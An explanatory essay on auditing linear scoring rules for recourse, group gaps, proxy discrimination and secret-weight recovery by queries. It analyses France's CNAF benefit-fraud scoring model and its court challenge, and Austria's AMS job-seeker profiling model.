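- On 1,000 German loan applicants, they left gender out of the model and compared men and women who had the same outcome and similar predicted risk. The cost of recourse still differed between the sexes.

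*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) defines a feature's responsiveness score for a particular person as the share of permitted changes to that feature that would reverse the decision. Our tenant's years in the job could change to any whole number from 3 to 10, and only 9 and 10 would lead to approval, so the score is 2/8 = 0.25. The other three features score zero. If the office explained the refusal by the feature with the most negative contribution, it would name part-time work, and the tenant might go full-time and be refused again.

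Explanations of a refusal often seem to list only features that could not have reversed it on their own. On data about home-equity credit lines, a logistic regression refused 56.1 percent of people. Of these, 41.0 percent could have reversed the decision by changing one feature, 36.8 percent needed to change two or more, and 22.2 percent had no recourse. Cheon and colleagues then listed the four most important features for each refusal according to SHAP, a common method based on Shapley values. In 77.3 percent of cases, none of the four could have reversed the decision by itself. Much of that was unavoidable, because 59 percent of refused people had no such feature. But among those who did, the list included one only about 55 percent of the time.

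Linear models did not consistently leave more or fewer people without recourse than other models. On the home-equity data, a random forest left 31.3 percent of refused people without recourse, more than the logistic regression did. On another data set, the forest left 0.2 percent without recourse and the logistic regression left 15.6 percent. One advantage of a linear rule is that once a change is large enough to get someone approved, a larger change in the same direction also works. Under a nonlinear model, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99 percent of the available credit who would have been approved at 66 percent but not at 55 percent.

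None of these results comes from a lender's own model, and they assume applicants can make any change within basic limits, such as not getting younger. Real applicants have fewer options. A change that reverses the decision may also have no effect on the outcome the lender cares about. For example, Ustun and colleagues list getting a telephone as one of the changes for the German applicants.

### Differences between groups

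Auditors often want to know whether a rule treats groups differently on average. For a linear score, the difference between two groups' averages has an exact breakdown:

$$\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B = \sum_i w_i\,(\bar{x}_{iA} - \bar{x}_{iB})$$

Suppose 60 percent of the women who apply for loans work part-time, compared with 20 percent of the men. This feature alone lowers women's average score by 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2 relative to men's, although the rule has no variable for sex. With invented averages for the other features, the full breakdown is:

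| Feature | Weight | Women's average | Men's average | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in current job | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.10 |
| Part-time work | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.20 |
| Missed payments | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.12 |
| Guarantor | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | −0.18 |

The weights fill one column of this table, but the auditor has to get the group averages in the next two from somewhere else. The same rule would produce no gap from part-time work in a city where men and women work the same hours. An agency that doesn't record sex can't supply the averages. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) lists a duty to collect and disclose data on membership in legally protected groups as one possible remedy for discrimination by AI systems. The averages usually cover only applicants, so they would miss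 part-time workers who heard about the rule and didn't apply.

A gap in average scores doesn't determine the gap in decisions. Suppose every woman scores 0.9, while half the men score 0.4 and half score 1.4. Both groups average 0.9, but if the approval cutoff is between 0.9 and 1.4, the office approves no women and half of the men. The gap in decisions is usually measured by statistical parity, which *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) defines as the absolute difference between two groups' rates of favorable decisions. In this example it is 0.5. To compute it, the auditor needs individual records, or at least the distribution of scores in each group.

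*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) adds that measuring a difference in outcomes does not establish its cause, which matters for legal arguments, a defense of business necessity and the choice of remedy. The breakdown shows part of the cause by identifying the features that produce the gap. It does not show whether part-time work deserves a penalty, or whether the 0.5 reflects something about part-time workers or is an effect of sex.

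### Proxies

Deleting a protected attribute before fitting a model can move its effect onto the features that are correlated with it. Suppose the rent office fits a rule to caseworkers' past ratings of applicants. Half the applicants are women, and the shares who work part-time are again 60 and 20 percent. The caseworkers took off 0.25 points for part-time work and 0.6 points for being a woman, so the ratings follow

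$$\text{rating} = 1.0 - 0.25\,(\text{part-time}) - 0.6\,(\text{woman})$$

Now the office deletes sex and refits. Women make up 75 percent of the part-time workers but only 33 percent of the full-time workers, so part-time work is a clue to sex. The new weight on part-time work is

$$-0.25 - 0.6\,(0.75 - 0.33) = -0.5$$

Half of this weight is a penalty for part-time work, and the other half is left over from the penalty for women. Part-time men now bear some of the penalty for women too, and full-time women avoid some of it.

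In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) propose fitting the model with the protected attribute included, so that the other weights don't pick up its effect, and then giving everyone the average value of the attribute when computing scores. Using the average changes only the intercept of a linear rule. Half the applicants are women, so everyone loses 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points, and the rule becomes 0.7 − 0.25 × (part-time). The table compares the four options. Error is the average squared difference between the rule's score and the past rating.

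| Version | Weight on part-time work | Women's average minus men's | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex included | −0.25 (and −0.6 for women) | −0.70 | 0 |
| Sex deleted | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.075 |
| Sex included, then averaged out | −0.25 | −0.10 | 0.090 |
| Sex and part-time work deleted | none | 0 | 0.135 |

Pope and Sydnor claim that their method can eliminate proxy effects while keeping more predictive accuracy than banning every contentious variable would. The last two rows fit that claim. Prince and Schwarcz similarly suggest requiring firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of features that raise no legal concern.

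An auditor can't tell from a published weight of −0.5 or −0.25 which procedure the office followed. To find out, the auditor has to refit the model with the protected attribute added and see whether the other weights change. This requires the original training data, and if a committee chose the weights, there is no fit to repeat.

The remedy requires knowing everyone's protected characteristics. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) says this may be problematic in itself. It proposes a neural network that can learn from partial information about those characteristics, but using one means giving up the readable weights.

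Averaging also leaves women scoring 0.1 lower than men on average, because more women work part-time. Someone who considers part-time work a legitimate factor will accept this gap, but someone who thinks the groups should have equal averages won't. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* finds the same conflict when it compares a model that is free of discrimination in the first sense with three popular standards of group fairness, and calls the outcome puzzling. The method also assumes that the 0.25 contains no bias. If caseworkers were hard on part-time workers because they associated part-time work with women, the 0.25 includes some of that bias, and averaging over sex won't remove it.

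Averaging does harm when the attribute is there to correct another feature. If the US transplant network averaged sex out of MELD 3.0, men and women would get the same fraction of the 1.33 points, and women would again score too low for their risk.

A proxy can also be a combination of features. Suppose a score gives two features weights of 0.5 and -0.5, and the first feature is always 1 higher than the second for women and equal to it for men. Both features could vary so much between people that neither predicts sex well alone, but together the two terms add exactly 0.5 to every woman's score and nothing to any man's. An auditor who checked the features one at a time would miss this. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) define proxy use as a part of the model that is closely correlated with the protected attribute and influences the output. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression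 Models*, they give an efficient way to search a linear regression for such parts, with an exemption for inputs whose use counts as a business necessity. The search also needs data on the protected attribute.

### Recovering secret weights

If an agency keeps its weights secret but reveals the probabilities it computes, an outsider can often work out the weights. In a two-action policy, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features plus an intercept, so each probability gives one linear equation in the weights and intercept. A rule with $d$ features has $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ well-chosen queries are enough.

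Suppose another office refers tenants to a caseworker using only months of arrears and an eviction notice, and an auditor can submit test files:

| Arrears, notice | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.269 | −1.00 | intercept = −1.00 |
| 1, 0 | 0.401 | −0.40 | arrears weight = −0.40 + 1.00 = 0.60 |
| 0, 1 | 0.622 | 0.50 | notice weight = 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.50 |

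The queries have to be independent. Three files with 0, 1 and 2 months of arrears and no notice would give no information about the weight on the notice. Rounded answers also make the estimates less precise. If the office rounded its answers to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the auditor would estimate weights of 0.44 and 1.25, and would need more queries to do better.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced this technique in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* as an attack on companies that charge for predictions. They recovered every two-class logistic regression they tried, using 41 queries on average and at most 113. At Google's prices at the time, this would have cost less than ten cents. An auditor can use the same method if they know how the office codes its features. If the office converts ages into bands before scoring, changing the queried age one year at a time will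 produce flat stretches and jumps in the score.

An auditor can recover only the differences between actions' weights from a softmax policy's probabilities, because adding the same numbers to every action's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the rent office example, the auditor can compare two files that differ only by one month of arrears. The comparison shows that the arrears weight is 0.1 lower for paying than for a referral, and 0.4 lower for requesting documents than for a referral. The auditor can't recover the weights themselves (0.5 for paying, 0.2 for requesting documents and 0.6 for a referral), but doesn't need them to predict the policy. If the office uses a temperature other than 1, the auditor recovers the differences divided by the temperature, which are also enough to predict the policy.

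Tramèr and colleagues treated the softmax equations as nonlinear. For a model with five classes and 530 unknowns, 265 queries gave 99.96 percent agreement with the original on test data, and 530 gave complete agreement. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities makes the equations linear, so 106 queries with precise answers should be enough for that model, one for each of its 105 features and one for the intercepts. An office that draws an action at random and reports only the action is much harder to study, because the auditor would have to submit the same file about 400 times to estimate a probability near one half to within 5 percentage points.

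For a clipped rule, the auditor has to choose files in the active range. The rent office's grant is $100 + 200x_1 + 150x_2 - 100x_3$ dollars, between 0 and 600. If a tenant is four months behind, adding an eviction notice leaves the grant at 600, and the auditor might conclude that the notice has no weight. A tenant who is one month behind with a complete file gets 300. From there, the grant rises to 500 with another month of arrears or 450 with a notice, or falls to 200 with a missing document. These four grants determine the whole formula apart from the limits.

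### When the answer is only yes or no

A yes-or-no answer is less informative, because it shows only which side of the threshold a case is on. Suppose a rule approves an applicant when $0.6x_1 + 1.5x_2 \ge 3$, and both features can take any value from 0 up. The auditor can set $x_2$ to zero and search for the value of $x_1$ where the answer changes by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining interval. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The answer changes at $x_1 = 5$, and the same search along the other feature gives $x_2 = 2$, so the first weight is 2/5 of the second. The two searches take twenty queries instead of three, and the auditor still doesn't know the scale of the weights, because doubling both weights and the threshold would leave every answer the same. For more complex models, Tramèr and colleagues needed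 up to 100 times as many queries when they had only the predicted class.

Explanations can make up for the missing information. Yadav and colleagues consider an owner who, for each query, also returns the closest case that would get the opposite answer. The shortest route to a straight boundary runs at right angles to it, so the change in each feature is proportional to its weight. For an applicant at (0, 0) in the last example, the closest approved case is about (0.69, 1.72), and the ratio of the two changes is again 2/5. One explanation gives all the relative weights, however many features there are. This assumes that the owner is truthful and measures straight-line distance. An explanation limited to changes a person could make would often reveal less.

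An auditor who has no explanations and doesn't know the rule's form can still test pairs of files that differ only in one feature. If that difference changes the decision in 1 percent of pairs, testing about 300 random pairs gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such pair.

An auditor who sees only yes-or-no answers can need to ask about every applicant to find the exact rule, even with two features. If the applicants are points on a circle, a straight line can cut off any one of them, so the rule might refuse someone the auditor hasn't asked about yet. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) builds on an example of this kind and argues that auditing for group differences needs less information than learning the rule. When two cases from different groups get the same answer, the auditor doesn't need to know whether it was yes or no. If the circle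 has 500 women and 500 men, refusing one person changes the approval gap by only 0.2 percentage points, so missing that person hardly affects the auditor's estimate of the gap.

Ajarra and Basu define a measure of complexity for auditing that is never larger than the standard one for learning. It is based on counting patterns of decisions as the same when they give the same audit result. For example, if the features of two women and one man allow a linear rule to give them any of the eight possible patterns of yes and no, the difference in approval rates between the women and the man can take only five values (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). The reduction in samples may be small in practice, since the number needed for either auditing or learning grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error. With 400 women and 400 men, the approval gap is uncertain by up to about 7 percentage points either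 way, and halving that uncertainty requires four times as many people.

### Owners who change the rule

An audit by queries covers only the rule that answered them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a 2020 study of polarization on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. An owner could also deliberately change a rule after passing an audit.

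*Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) introduced a standard for this situation called manipulation-proofness. The auditor chooses enough queries that any new rule giving the same answers must have nearly the same gap between groups. Ajarra and Basu object that this can take so many queries that the owner can hardly change the model, even for good reasons. In their framework, the owner announces what type of model will replace the current one, and the auditor identifies which models of that type would keep the gap the same. They tested this by replacing logistic regressions with neural networks and random forests. With 1,000 samples, the error in the estimated gap was about 2.3 percentage points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 on student data.

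Keeping the gap between groups the same protects the groups but not the individuals in them. A new rule could approve 30 percent of women and 30 percent of men, as the old one did, but choose entirely different people.

Linear rules leave an owner less room to cheat than flexible models do. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) finds that audits get harder as model capacity grows, and that the owner of a large model can always game an audit without losing much accuracy. It concludes that regulators need more than query access. If a linear rule returns exact probabilities, the answers to $d + 1$ independent queries determine its weights, so any other linear rule would answer at least one of those queries differently.

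An office could show the auditor one rule and use another for applicants. To catch this, the auditor has to recompute real decisions from the files. If the office departed from its published rule in 2 percent of cases, a random sample of 150 files would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those cases.

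## Two published scoring systems: French family benefits and Austrian job seekers

Journalists, campaigners and lawyers have run several of these tests on a formula that helps France's family benefits agency choose whom to check. The agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), pays 13.8 million households through local offices called CAFs. Every month its software scores each household for the risk of a large overpayment. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026*, the scores led to about 166,000 checks in 2024. These were under 1 percent of all checks, most of which are automatic comparisons with other agencies' records, but they included 46 percent of home visits. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, inspectors can arrive unannounced, count toothbrushes to guess how many people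 live in a home, question neighbors and go through bank records.

### How outsiders got the French code

The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, supported by collectives of benefit recipients, asked CNAF for the source code. CNAF refused, arguing that fraudsters who knew the criteria could put together files to get around them. In December 2022, France's commission on access to administrative documents said CNAF could keep the current version secret but had to release the old ones, as a lawyer for the group recalls in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*. CNAF sent two old versions in 2023, with several variable names blacked out.

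The newspaper *Le Monde* made its own request in June 2023 and shared the results with Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom. CNAF provided both old models with all the variable names visible. It also provided the model then in use, but hid all but ten of its variable names. The journalists therefore focused on the model CNAF had used from 2014 until around the start of 2020.

### The model of 2014 to 2020

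This model is a logistic regression with 33 variables, which together have more than 100 possible values. Each value has a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89. The program adds up the coefficients for a household's values to get a raw score, which can range from −12.89 to 9.83, and converts it into a risk score between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes a risk score of 0.5.

The signs of the coefficients show which circumstances raised or lowered the score. A high income lowered it a great deal, while a low disposable income and benefits for poor households raised it. Having children raised it, especially children over 18, and so did being young or receiving disability benefits. Divorce and other declared changes in the family had some of the largest effects. With the weights, anyone can explain why the algorithm selected a file. Before their release, according to La Quadrature du Net, a CAF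 director had called the algorithm "neutral" and even "the opposite of discrimination", arguing that nobody could explain its selections.

La Quadrature du Net found that one of the strongest increases in the score applied to people who worked while receiving the adult disability allowance, and that only allowance recipients with jobs were targeted more heavily. "Disability raises the score" would therefore be too broad a summary. The group also found no variable for single parents, but one variable counted the total months that the adults in a household had worked over a year, which can reach 24 for a couple but only 12 for a single parent.

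The strangest variable was the time since the household last emailed the agency. An email within the last two months lowered the score, an email three to four months ago raised it, and after five months the score fell again. Lighthouse Reports could not find out how CNAF had chosen these limits. A household at 0.52 could pass 0.6 because its last email was three to four months old. That is a move from 0.08 to at least 0.41 on the raw scale, a third of a point from one variable and more than a third of the largest coefficient in the model. An auditor who had written down the expected direction of each feature would have questioned this variable, because it is hard to see why the risk of an overpayment would rise and then fall with the age of an email.

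The 0.6 figure is rough. Regional offices carry out the checks, so the score that leads to a check probably varies by region. Lighthouse Reports used 0.6 as a cut-off because 89 percent of the people the model had flagged scored at least that much. This doesn't mean most people who score 0.6 get a check. Under the next version of the model, 37 percent of files with scores of 0.9 or more went unchecked for twelve months, according to CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025).

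### Average scores without average households

The journalists had the formula but no records of real households, so they built profiles. For a struggling parent, for example, they fixed the variables for having children and for a low income, and let all the others vary. They computed the lowest raw score $a$ and the highest raw score $b$ that such a person could have, and averaged the logistic curve between the two:

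$$\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \frac{dz}{1+e^{-z}} = \frac{\ln(1+e^b)-\ln(1+e^a)}{b-a}$$

A family with a stable income came out at 0.33 and a person who works and receives disability benefits at 0.66.

This calculation treats every raw score between the two extremes as equally common. If a profile's raw scores can run from −6 to 2, the formula gives an average risk score of 0.27. But if nearly all real households with that profile are near −4, their typical risk score is 0.02, and if they are near 0, it is 0.5. There may also be no real households at the extremes. Lighthouse Reports points out that having a child aged 12 to 18 raises the score and being over 34 lowers it, yet most people with a child of that age are over 34.

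Applying the method to the whole model, with nothing fixed, gives an idea of the size of the problem. The range from −12.89 to 9.83 gives an "average household" a risk of 0.43. In a logistic regression with an intercept, the average prediction for the fitted cases equals the share of those cases that had the outcome. In CNAF's random samples from 2022 and 2023, 18 percent of cases had the outcome. The older data may have differed, and CNAF may have adjusted its sample before fitting, but the true average was probably well below 0.43.

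The profiles are still useful for comparison, because the gap between 0.33 and 0.66 reflects real coefficients and shows which way the formula pushes each group. They do not show that the typical disabled worker was past the cut-off. La Quadrature du Net instead compared complete invented households with two children, varying only employment, income, benefits, marital status and disability. It found much lower scores for affluent families than for families on minimum benefits, but warned that its simulated scores rested on many assumptions and were for information only.

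The missing data also prevented anyone outside CNAF from testing whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others. CNAF released totals for over 700,000 investigations triggered by the model since 2019. In 35 percent of them the household had to repay money, and in 17 percent CNAF owed the household money. Comparing false alarms would have required the same figures for single parents and disabled people.

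CNAF told the journalists that the aim was to sort files by complexity and that its variables were statistically justified and used "without discriminatory intent". It gave no evidence for the statistical claim. Its director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed that the agency had never audited any of its models for bias.

### The model CNAF published in 2026

On January 15, 2026, CNAF published the code of a new model and the explanatory note. The agency calls the model the first result of an approach that considers ethics from the start, and says it kept logistic regression so that people could understand the model. The analysts fitted the model to about 12,000 randomly selected files that inspectors had checked, so it does not learn from earlier decisions about whom to suspect.

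The model predicts whether a household has been receiving too much in benefits for at least six months, by at least €600 in total. Lighthouse Reports had described the same target for the previous model as €600 a month. A total of €600 over six months is €100 a month, so the two descriptions give a high score different meanings.

CNAF removed sex, address, nationality, earlier checks and disputes before fitting the model. It also removed nearly all data on behavior, such as contacts with the agency, so the email variable is gone. It kept a sensitive variable only if the benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments. Disability benefits passed that test, but the analysts later dropped them because they added too little statistically.

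The score has two parts, because since March 2025 the state has filled in most of the income figures on quarterly benefit declarations. A first model with 17 variables covers the months before this change and a second with 11 covers the months after it. These are some of their odds ratios:

| Feature | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| All benefits above €1,400 a month (compared with under €200) | 1.9 | 2.9 |
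| Minimum income benefit above €560 a month | 1.8 | not used |
| Two or more changes in entitlement to minimum income benefit | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Partner without a job | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage (compared with none) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| File managed by a guardian | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Repeated downward corrections of the state's income figures | not used | 2.9 |

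A reader can compare two households by multiplying each one's odds ratios. In one household, a couple both work, together earn over twice the minimum wage and get under €200 in benefits. The first model gives them odds ratios of 0.8 for two earners and 0.5 for income, for a product of 0.4. In the other, a single parent earns slightly more than the minimum wage, gets €600 in benefits, including €260 of in-work benefit, and receives child support. The single parent's odds ratios multiply to 1.1 × 1.5 × 2.7 × 1.9, or about 8.5. All else equal, the single parent's odds are 21 times the couple's. The note's tables list no intercept, so turning these odds into probabilities requires the code.

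The final score is harder to interpret than either model's score because it averages the two, weighted by the number of months each model covers. With 14 months before the change and 10 after, scores of 0.60 and 0.30 combine to 0.475. An average of two logistic curves is not a logistic curve, so none of the odds ratios in the table applies exactly to the final score. The averaging will continue until March 2027, when the first model drops out.

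### Mistakes that are easy to make with the French table

CNAF misreads one of its own odds ratios as a ratio of scores. It writes that the score goes up "by a factor of 2.9" when someone repeatedly corrects the income figures downward. An odds ratio of 2.9 would raise a household's risk from 18 percent to 39 percent, which is 2.2 times as high.

The note is unusually helpful in another way. Next to each odds ratio, CNAF gives the share of files with a large overpayment in the random samples, and the two sometimes point in opposite directions:

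| Feature | Share with a large overpayment | Share in the comparison group | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family allowances above €525 a month | 29% | 19% | 0.8 |
| Support plan for minimum income recipients | 30% | 17% | 0.9 |
| Basic rate of the supplement for large families | 14% | 17% | 1.4 |

Families with high allowances have more overpayments than other households, but the formula lowers their score because it has already raised it for the other benefits these families tend to get. Someone who had only the odds ratios might think that these large families were low-risk.

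CNAF also gives a reason for nearly every coefficient. It says the coefficient for support plans is 0.9 because these recipients are in regular contact with their CAF and so make fewer mistakes. That could be true, but only about 240 of the 12,000 files had such a plan, and about 72 of those had a large overpayment. Even in the best case, samples of this size give a 95 percent interval of about 0.7 to 1.2, so the data are consistent with no effect. The note gives no intervals, and a plausible explanation can make a coefficient look better established than it is.

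One variable has a misleading name. CNAF's overview lists "presence of child support" as increasing the risk, but in the detailed table, households that declared receiving child support and households that declared receiving none both have an odds ratio of 1.9. The comparison group is the 45 percent of households to whom the question didn't apply, apparently because they don't file quarterly income declarations. The variable therefore seems to identify people on benefits that require such declarations, mostly benefits for people with low incomes. In its analysis of the old code, La Quadrature du Net had argued that CNAF could delete direct references to minimum benefits and still target nearly the same people through a variable for quarterly declarations.

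The second model drops the amount of minimum income benefit, but other variables can still raise recipients' scores. Its odds ratios for high total benefits and for moving on and off minimum income benefit are both higher than in the first model. The second model also drops the variable for what the children in a household do, which had an odds ratio of 1.5 for a student, and its odds ratio for a child over 19 rises from 1.5 to 2.1. The new way of declaring income may explain part of these changes, but one would also expect them when analysts delete a feature and correlated features take over some of its effect.

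### A committee goes through the variables

CNAF set up an ethics committee in March 2025, with outside experts, board members, staff and representatives of associations that work with benefit recipients. The agency presented the 17 variables to the committee in June. *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (CNAF, 2025) reports that members asked the agency to justify the variables, explain why some groups would get high scores, and make sure that correlations with protected traits did not cause indirect discrimination.

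In October, members questioned the model's target. It is built to detect only overpayments, although inspectors also find households that have received too little. CNAF replied that 90 percent of underpayments are corrected within two years anyway, compared with 40 percent of overpayments. According to CNAF's minutes of the October meeting, members also pointed out that no algorithm can satisfy every standard of fairness at once, so someone has to choose. This discussion is not visible in the weights, because the target is chosen before the model is fitted. At the working group in November, members raised the possibility of a €1,000 threshold. CNAF could not estimate its effects without building a new model, which it considered a disproportionate amount of work.

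That working group examined one variable in detail, at the request of a member who was concerned about single parents. The variable describes what the claimant and partner do, and it has four categories:

| Category | Odds ratio (first model) | Share with a large overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Partner without a job | 1.3 | 29% |
| Both partners work | 0.8 | 8% |
| Claimant or partner retired | 0.8 | 8% |
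| Everyone else | 1 | 21% |

In CNAF's data, 98 percent of single-parent families fall in the last category. That category also includes single people without children, with or without jobs, and couples in which only the claimant's partner works. The group concluded that the variable doesn't discriminate directly against single parents, because it treats them the same as these other households. The group also found the categories unintuitive and advised CNAF to explain or change them.

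The second argument in the minutes, that the category carries no extra risk because its odds ratio is 1, fails because any reference category has an odds ratio of 1. If couples who both work were the reference, the same model would give single parents an odds ratio of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The argument from identical treatment would still hold, since single people without children would also have an odds ratio of 1.25.

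To assess indirect discrimination, the group needed figures that the coefficients do not contain. About 31 percent of single-parent families had a large and lasting overpayment, compared with 18 percent of all households, and single-parent families accounted for 27 percent of such overpayments. Together these figures imply that single-parent families are about 16 percent of households. Under the previous model, they made up 43 percent of the top 5 percent of scores and 49 percent of the top 1 percent. Their share of the top 5 percent is still 43 percent under the first new model and falls to 40 percent under the second.

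A formula that estimated everyone's risk correctly could also produce the 49 percent figure, because a group with a higher average risk will usually be even more common at the very top of a ranking. To find out whether the formula exaggerates the risk of single parents, CNAF would have to compare how often they and other households with the same score have overpayments. Even if the formula did not exaggerate their risk, single parents would still face far more checks than their share of the population would suggest.

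The share of single parents among those checked also depends on how many checks the agency carries out. CNAF expects it to be about half if inspectors check the top 1 percent of households, and 40 to 43 percent if they check the top 5 percent. An agency could therefore change this share by hiring more inspectors, without changing any weights.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, fifteen organizations led by La Quadrature du Net asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to strike down the scoring system. They had asked CNAF to abandon it, and CNAF did not answer. That silence counted as a refusal from September 16, 2024, and the organizations challenged this refusal in court. Ten more organizations joined the case in January 2026.

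The applicants' best evidence on group effects comes from CNAF itself. In an October 2025 study for the ethics committee, its statisticians compared recipients in the top 5 percent of scores with all recipients in 2024. *Mémoire en observations*, a brief of January 30, 2026 by the applicants' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, lists the groups that the study found over-represented under both the old and the new model. They include people on low incomes, single parents and especially single mothers, families receiving an allowance for a disabled child, and households in which the claimant or partner comes from outside the European Union. The new model has no variable for sex, nationality or disability benefits, so these differences arise through its other variables.

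According to the brief, CNAF told the court that the study was not reliable or significant. The dispute is partly about the study's focus on the top 5 percent of scores. Only about 1.9 percent of households had a check because of their score in 2021, so the people inspectors visit could differ from the top 5 percent. The lawyer considers it extremely unlikely that the differences would disappear in this smaller group. He is probably right about single parents, since their share under the old model was even larger in the top 1 percent. The brief gives no comparable figure for nationality.

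The Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, sent the court an opinion in October 2025. The opinion has not been published, but Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* quotes it as finding that a presumption of indirect discrimination "seems established", on the ground of economic vulnerability. La Quadrature du Net says the opinion "confirmed" serious discrimination, which is stronger than the words quoted. CNAF can still try to justify the difference when there is only a presumption. It argues that finding overpayments is a legitimate aim and that it needs targeting because it has few inspectors. It also points out that random checks would fall more heavily on households with no income, who make fewer mistakes because they have no earnings to declare.

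The lawyer bases his claim of direct discrimination on the weights. He argues that the formula treats people with a protected trait less favorably whenever a feature linked to that trait has an odds ratio above 1. CNAF replied that it needs this information to calculate benefits, and he answered that calculating what someone is owed differs from deciding whom to suspect. His answer seems fair, but his test is weaker, because whether an odds ratio is above 1 also depends on the reference category. A court should compare two categories with each other instead.

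The brief also needed information missing from CNAF's note. The lawyer found in the code that the categories for children's activities begin at age 16, which the note does not state. The note also does not explain whether income is per person or per household.

The case also depends partly on whether the score makes the decision. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can count as such a decision. Inspectors at CNAF get a list ordered by score, but they also use other information and plan efficient routes for home visits. The November minutes contain evidence for both sides. According to the minutes, inspectors check nearly everyone in the top 1 percent, but 37 percent of those who score at least 0.9 go a year without a check.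 Both can be true if many more than 1 percent of households score at least 0.9.

The decision under challenge dates from 2024, when CNAF was using the model it had built in 2018. At the end of January 2026 the applicants still didn't have that model's variables and odds ratios, and had just asked for them again. They could analyze the formulas used before and after it, and they used the newer one to argue, as a fallback, that the system had been unlawful since January 2026 at the latest. La Quadrature du Net (2026) expected the written phase to close that month and a public hearing to follow in the spring. In November 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a separate lawsuit over protocols that allow exchanges between the police and welfare agencies, after finding that CAFs had carried out checks at the police's request. A household selected this way may have a low score, and nobody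 could explain its inspection from the formula.

### Austria's three groups

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a logistic model to decide how to distribute support among job seekers. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), who built it, describe it in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*. The model makes two forecasts, which sort people into three groups:

- High chances: at least a 66 percent probability of three months' work within the next seven months.
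- Low chances: less than a 25 percent probability of six months' work within the next two years.
- Medium chances: everyone else.

The agency planned to give the middle group priority for expensive help such as training. It expected people with high chances to manage with less help, and planned cheaper support for people with low chances.

The published formula for the short-term forecast has a coefficient of −0.14 for women, which multiplies a woman's odds of finding work by 0.87 compared with a man whose other features are the same. A probability of 50 percent becomes 46.5 percent. Another coefficient, −0.15, applies to people with care duties, but the agency counted care duties only for women. A mother's score could therefore fall by 0.29 in total, which lowers a probability of 50 percent to 43 percent, while a father with the same duties lost nothing. The agency said that having children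 did not reduce men's chances in its data.

These numbers caused a public outcry. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, defended them as a description of a labor market that disadvantages women, and said that caseworkers would make the final decision. He also argued that a lower score could bring a woman more help. The arithmetic supports this near the upper threshold, where a man with a 67 percent chance falls in the high group and an otherwise identical woman, with a 64 percent chance, falls in the middle group, which has priority. Near the lower threshold, a negative weight would instead push someone out of the priority group, but that threshold uses the two-year forecast, which has its own coefficients.

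Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, objected that a system of this kind carries past inequality into decisions about who gets help. The AMS used dozens of variants of the model, for example for people with incomplete work histories, but published only a small part of them, so the researchers had little to examine. Outsiders also can't calculate how often the forecasts are wrong for women and for men from the coefficients alone, because that requires records of who later found work.

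### A negative weight with an error in the other direction

In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) applied a reconstruction of the model to such records for young job seekers in Vienna. It would have put more than 30 percent of them in the wrong group. It also tended to place women wrongly in the high-chance group, which doesn't have priority for support. People who read the −0.14 had worried that the model was too pessimistic about women, but on this data it was too optimistic.

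An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the model gives a certain kind of man a 71 percent chance of finding work, and 71 percent of these men do. The −0.14 gives women with the same features a 68 percent chance, which puts them in the high group as well. If only 60 percent of these women find work, they belong in the middle group, and they miss out on support because the model placed them too high. A weight of about −0.49 would have fitted them. Setting the −0.14 to zero, as a critic might have suggested, would raise their forecast to 71 percent and make the error worse.

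The finding comes from young people in one city, and the model may have made different errors for older women or in rural areas. It still shows that a negative weight does not imply an underestimate. Achterhold and colleagues also found that most standard methods for reducing bias made the model fairer without making it less accurate, so the AMS did not have to accept this error to get a good forecast.

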